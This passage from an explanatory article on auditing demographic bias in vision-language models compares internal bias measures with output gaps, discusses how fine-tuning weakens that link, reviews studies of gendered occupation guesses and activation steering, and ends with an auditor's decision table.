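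Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, because its strength varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved images for phrases naming a group, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. This shows that the agreement isn't automatic, but the objection still stands. A shared space makes some correlation likely without making it perfect, and a group whose phrases differ little in pleasantness would have a lower correlation for that reason alone.

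The average correlation of 0.83 covers 114 analyses, 42 of which are baselines that check, for instance, whether pleasant words retrieve pleasant pictures. Leaving out the baselines hardly changes the average. A more important limitation for an audit is that each correlation compares items within one group. A high correlation for Black women means that portraits with more negative internal scores retrieve more negative words, but Black women as a group could still get the same words as White women. The internal scores did differ between groups, averaging −1.43 for Black women, 0.45 for White women and 1.21 for Asian women in standardized units. To test whether such gaps predict gaps in the output, an auditor would have to compare them across many models.

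The internal measure in this study is also as close to the output as possible, because search uses the final image vector directly. A CAV or an SAE feature from a middle layer passes through several more layers, so it could correlate much less with the output.

### Why fine-tuning weakens the link

Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on data for a particular task. Ghate and colleagues cite three studies in which internal bias was a poor guide to behaviour after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues (2022) found only a weak correlation between the two in language models. Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing internal bias in language models before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results. Cabello and colleagues (2023) found no consistent correlation in fine-tuned models of images and text.

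For example, suppose a layer has a gender direction $v$ of length 1, and the score for "nurse" is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's activations. Moving the activations one unit along $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$. In zero-shot classification, $w$ is the text vector for "nurse", which is fixed by pretraining. Fine-tuning replaces $w$ with weights fitted to the new data and, in this example, leaves $v$ unchanged. $w \cdot v$ might then fall from 0.5 to 0 if a hospital's photographs show equal numbers of male and female nurses, or rise to 2 if nearly all the nurses are women.

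This also explains why Ghate and colleagues, who did not change $w$, found a strong link while the other studies found a weak one. An auditor can use an internal measure as a quick check on a search engine that uses CLIP unchanged, but should test a fine-tuned product by its outputs.

### Female associations and male answers

The VLMs that Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied in May 2026 mostly did not mention a faceless worker's gender but answered "male" when forced to choose, even for several occupations where the models' middle layers leaned female. They answered "male" for 72% to 97% of the babysitters, for instance, although 93% of American babysitters are women.

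The forced guesses don't simply follow the share of women in each occupation. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of the pictures of pilots, although 7% of pilots in the United States are women, and for only 2% of the pictures of maids and cleaners, although 86% of those workers are women. One possible reason is that the pictures still hint at gender. An annotator had removed those with visible gender markers, but an image generator might still draw a cleaner with broad shoulders. Asking people the same forced question about the same pictures would show how much of the "male" default comes from the images.

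To read the activations, Marin-Llobet and colleagues translated each image patch into the model's space of words and found the 20 nearest entries in a balanced list of male and female terms. If 14 are female and 6 are male, the patch scores

$$\frac{14 - 6}{20} = 0.4.$$

An image's score is the average of the strongest 5% of its patch scores. The score was close to zero in scenes without people, and shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal. Adding a visible man or woman to a kitchen scene shifted the score around that person in the expected direction.

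The readout works when gender is visible, but its meaning is less clear for a picture of a florist whose face isn't shown. The strongest 5% of patches might show flowers and an apron, which could be close to female words because women usually appear with them. A female score would then reflect the scene's associations rather than an internal classification of the worker as a woman.

A comparison with a linear probe doesn't settle this. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained the probe on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible, where it was 97% accurate in one layer and 94.5% in another. On the ambiguous pictures, its predictions correlated with the readout at $r = 0.52$ ($p = 0.003$), so the two measures share only about a quarter of their variation ($0.52^2 \approx 0.27$). The p-value also implies that the correlation used only about 30 data points, in which case the true correlation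 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers expected modest agreement because the probe had learned from obvious cues that the ambiguous pictures lack. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the probe can't confirm what the readout measures in those pictures.

Interventions give better evidence that the signal affects the model's answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16, in the middle of Qwen2-VL, and repeated the forced question on 20 pictures per occupation. "Female" answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers, from 10 to 8 for librarians and from 9 to 6 for pilots, and stayed at zero for firefighters. Only the drop for nurses is large, but all four changes are in the predicted direction.

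In a second experiment, they added a female direction, fitted on pictures of visibly male and female people, to the middle layers. For three occupations for which the model usually answered "male", the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the strength. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the female direction strongly enough can determine the answer, but this doesn't show how much the weaker natural signal contributes.

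The claim that the late layers suppress the female signal has less support. A VLM produces its answer from the last text token, which collects information from the image patches through attention. It may have collected the relevant information before the female signal fades. The patch activations aren't used after the last layer, so a drop there can't cause a male answer. Adding the female direction in late layers didn't change the answers, which fits this explanation, although the addition was also weaker relative to the activations there. Ablating the female signal reduced the number of "female" answers, which suggests that some of the signal reaches the output.

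Safety training doesn't seem to have created the pattern, because the version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same fading. A product that uses the activations directly might inherit the female lean instead of the male answers. In a small search test, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to florists and preschool teachers showed women. However, the women in the reference pictures were indoors and the men outdoors, so the search may have matched the scenes rather than the people's gender.

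### Putting the two results side by side

To make a fair comparison, an auditor should run both tests on the same photographs and write down her prediction before she sees the outputs. Suppose she suspects that a poor hair concept makes a face detector miss people with coily hair. Within that group, the detector should then miss more of the people with low readings for the hair concept. If it misses 12% of them and 4% of those with high readings, the readings help predict errors within the group, which the group label can't do. If it misses 8% of both, the skewed concept and the errors may simply occur in the same group. The CLIP attention-head audit also altered the suspected components and measured how much the output gap shrank.

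| Inside the model | In the outputs | What the auditor can conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | Gap | The concept may be causing the gap | Alter the concept and a matched random control, and measure the gap again on new photographs |
| Skew | No gap | The concept has no visible effect on this task with these images | Try other wordings and forced choices, and test any fine-tuned version or product that reuses the activations |
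| No skew | Gap | The system treats the groups differently, for a reason the inspection missed | Check the threshold, lighting and hairstyles in the test images, then inspect other concepts and layers |
| No skew | No gap | There is no sign of skew for these groups, concepts and tasks | Add rarer groups and combinations, with enough people to detect a gap that would matter |
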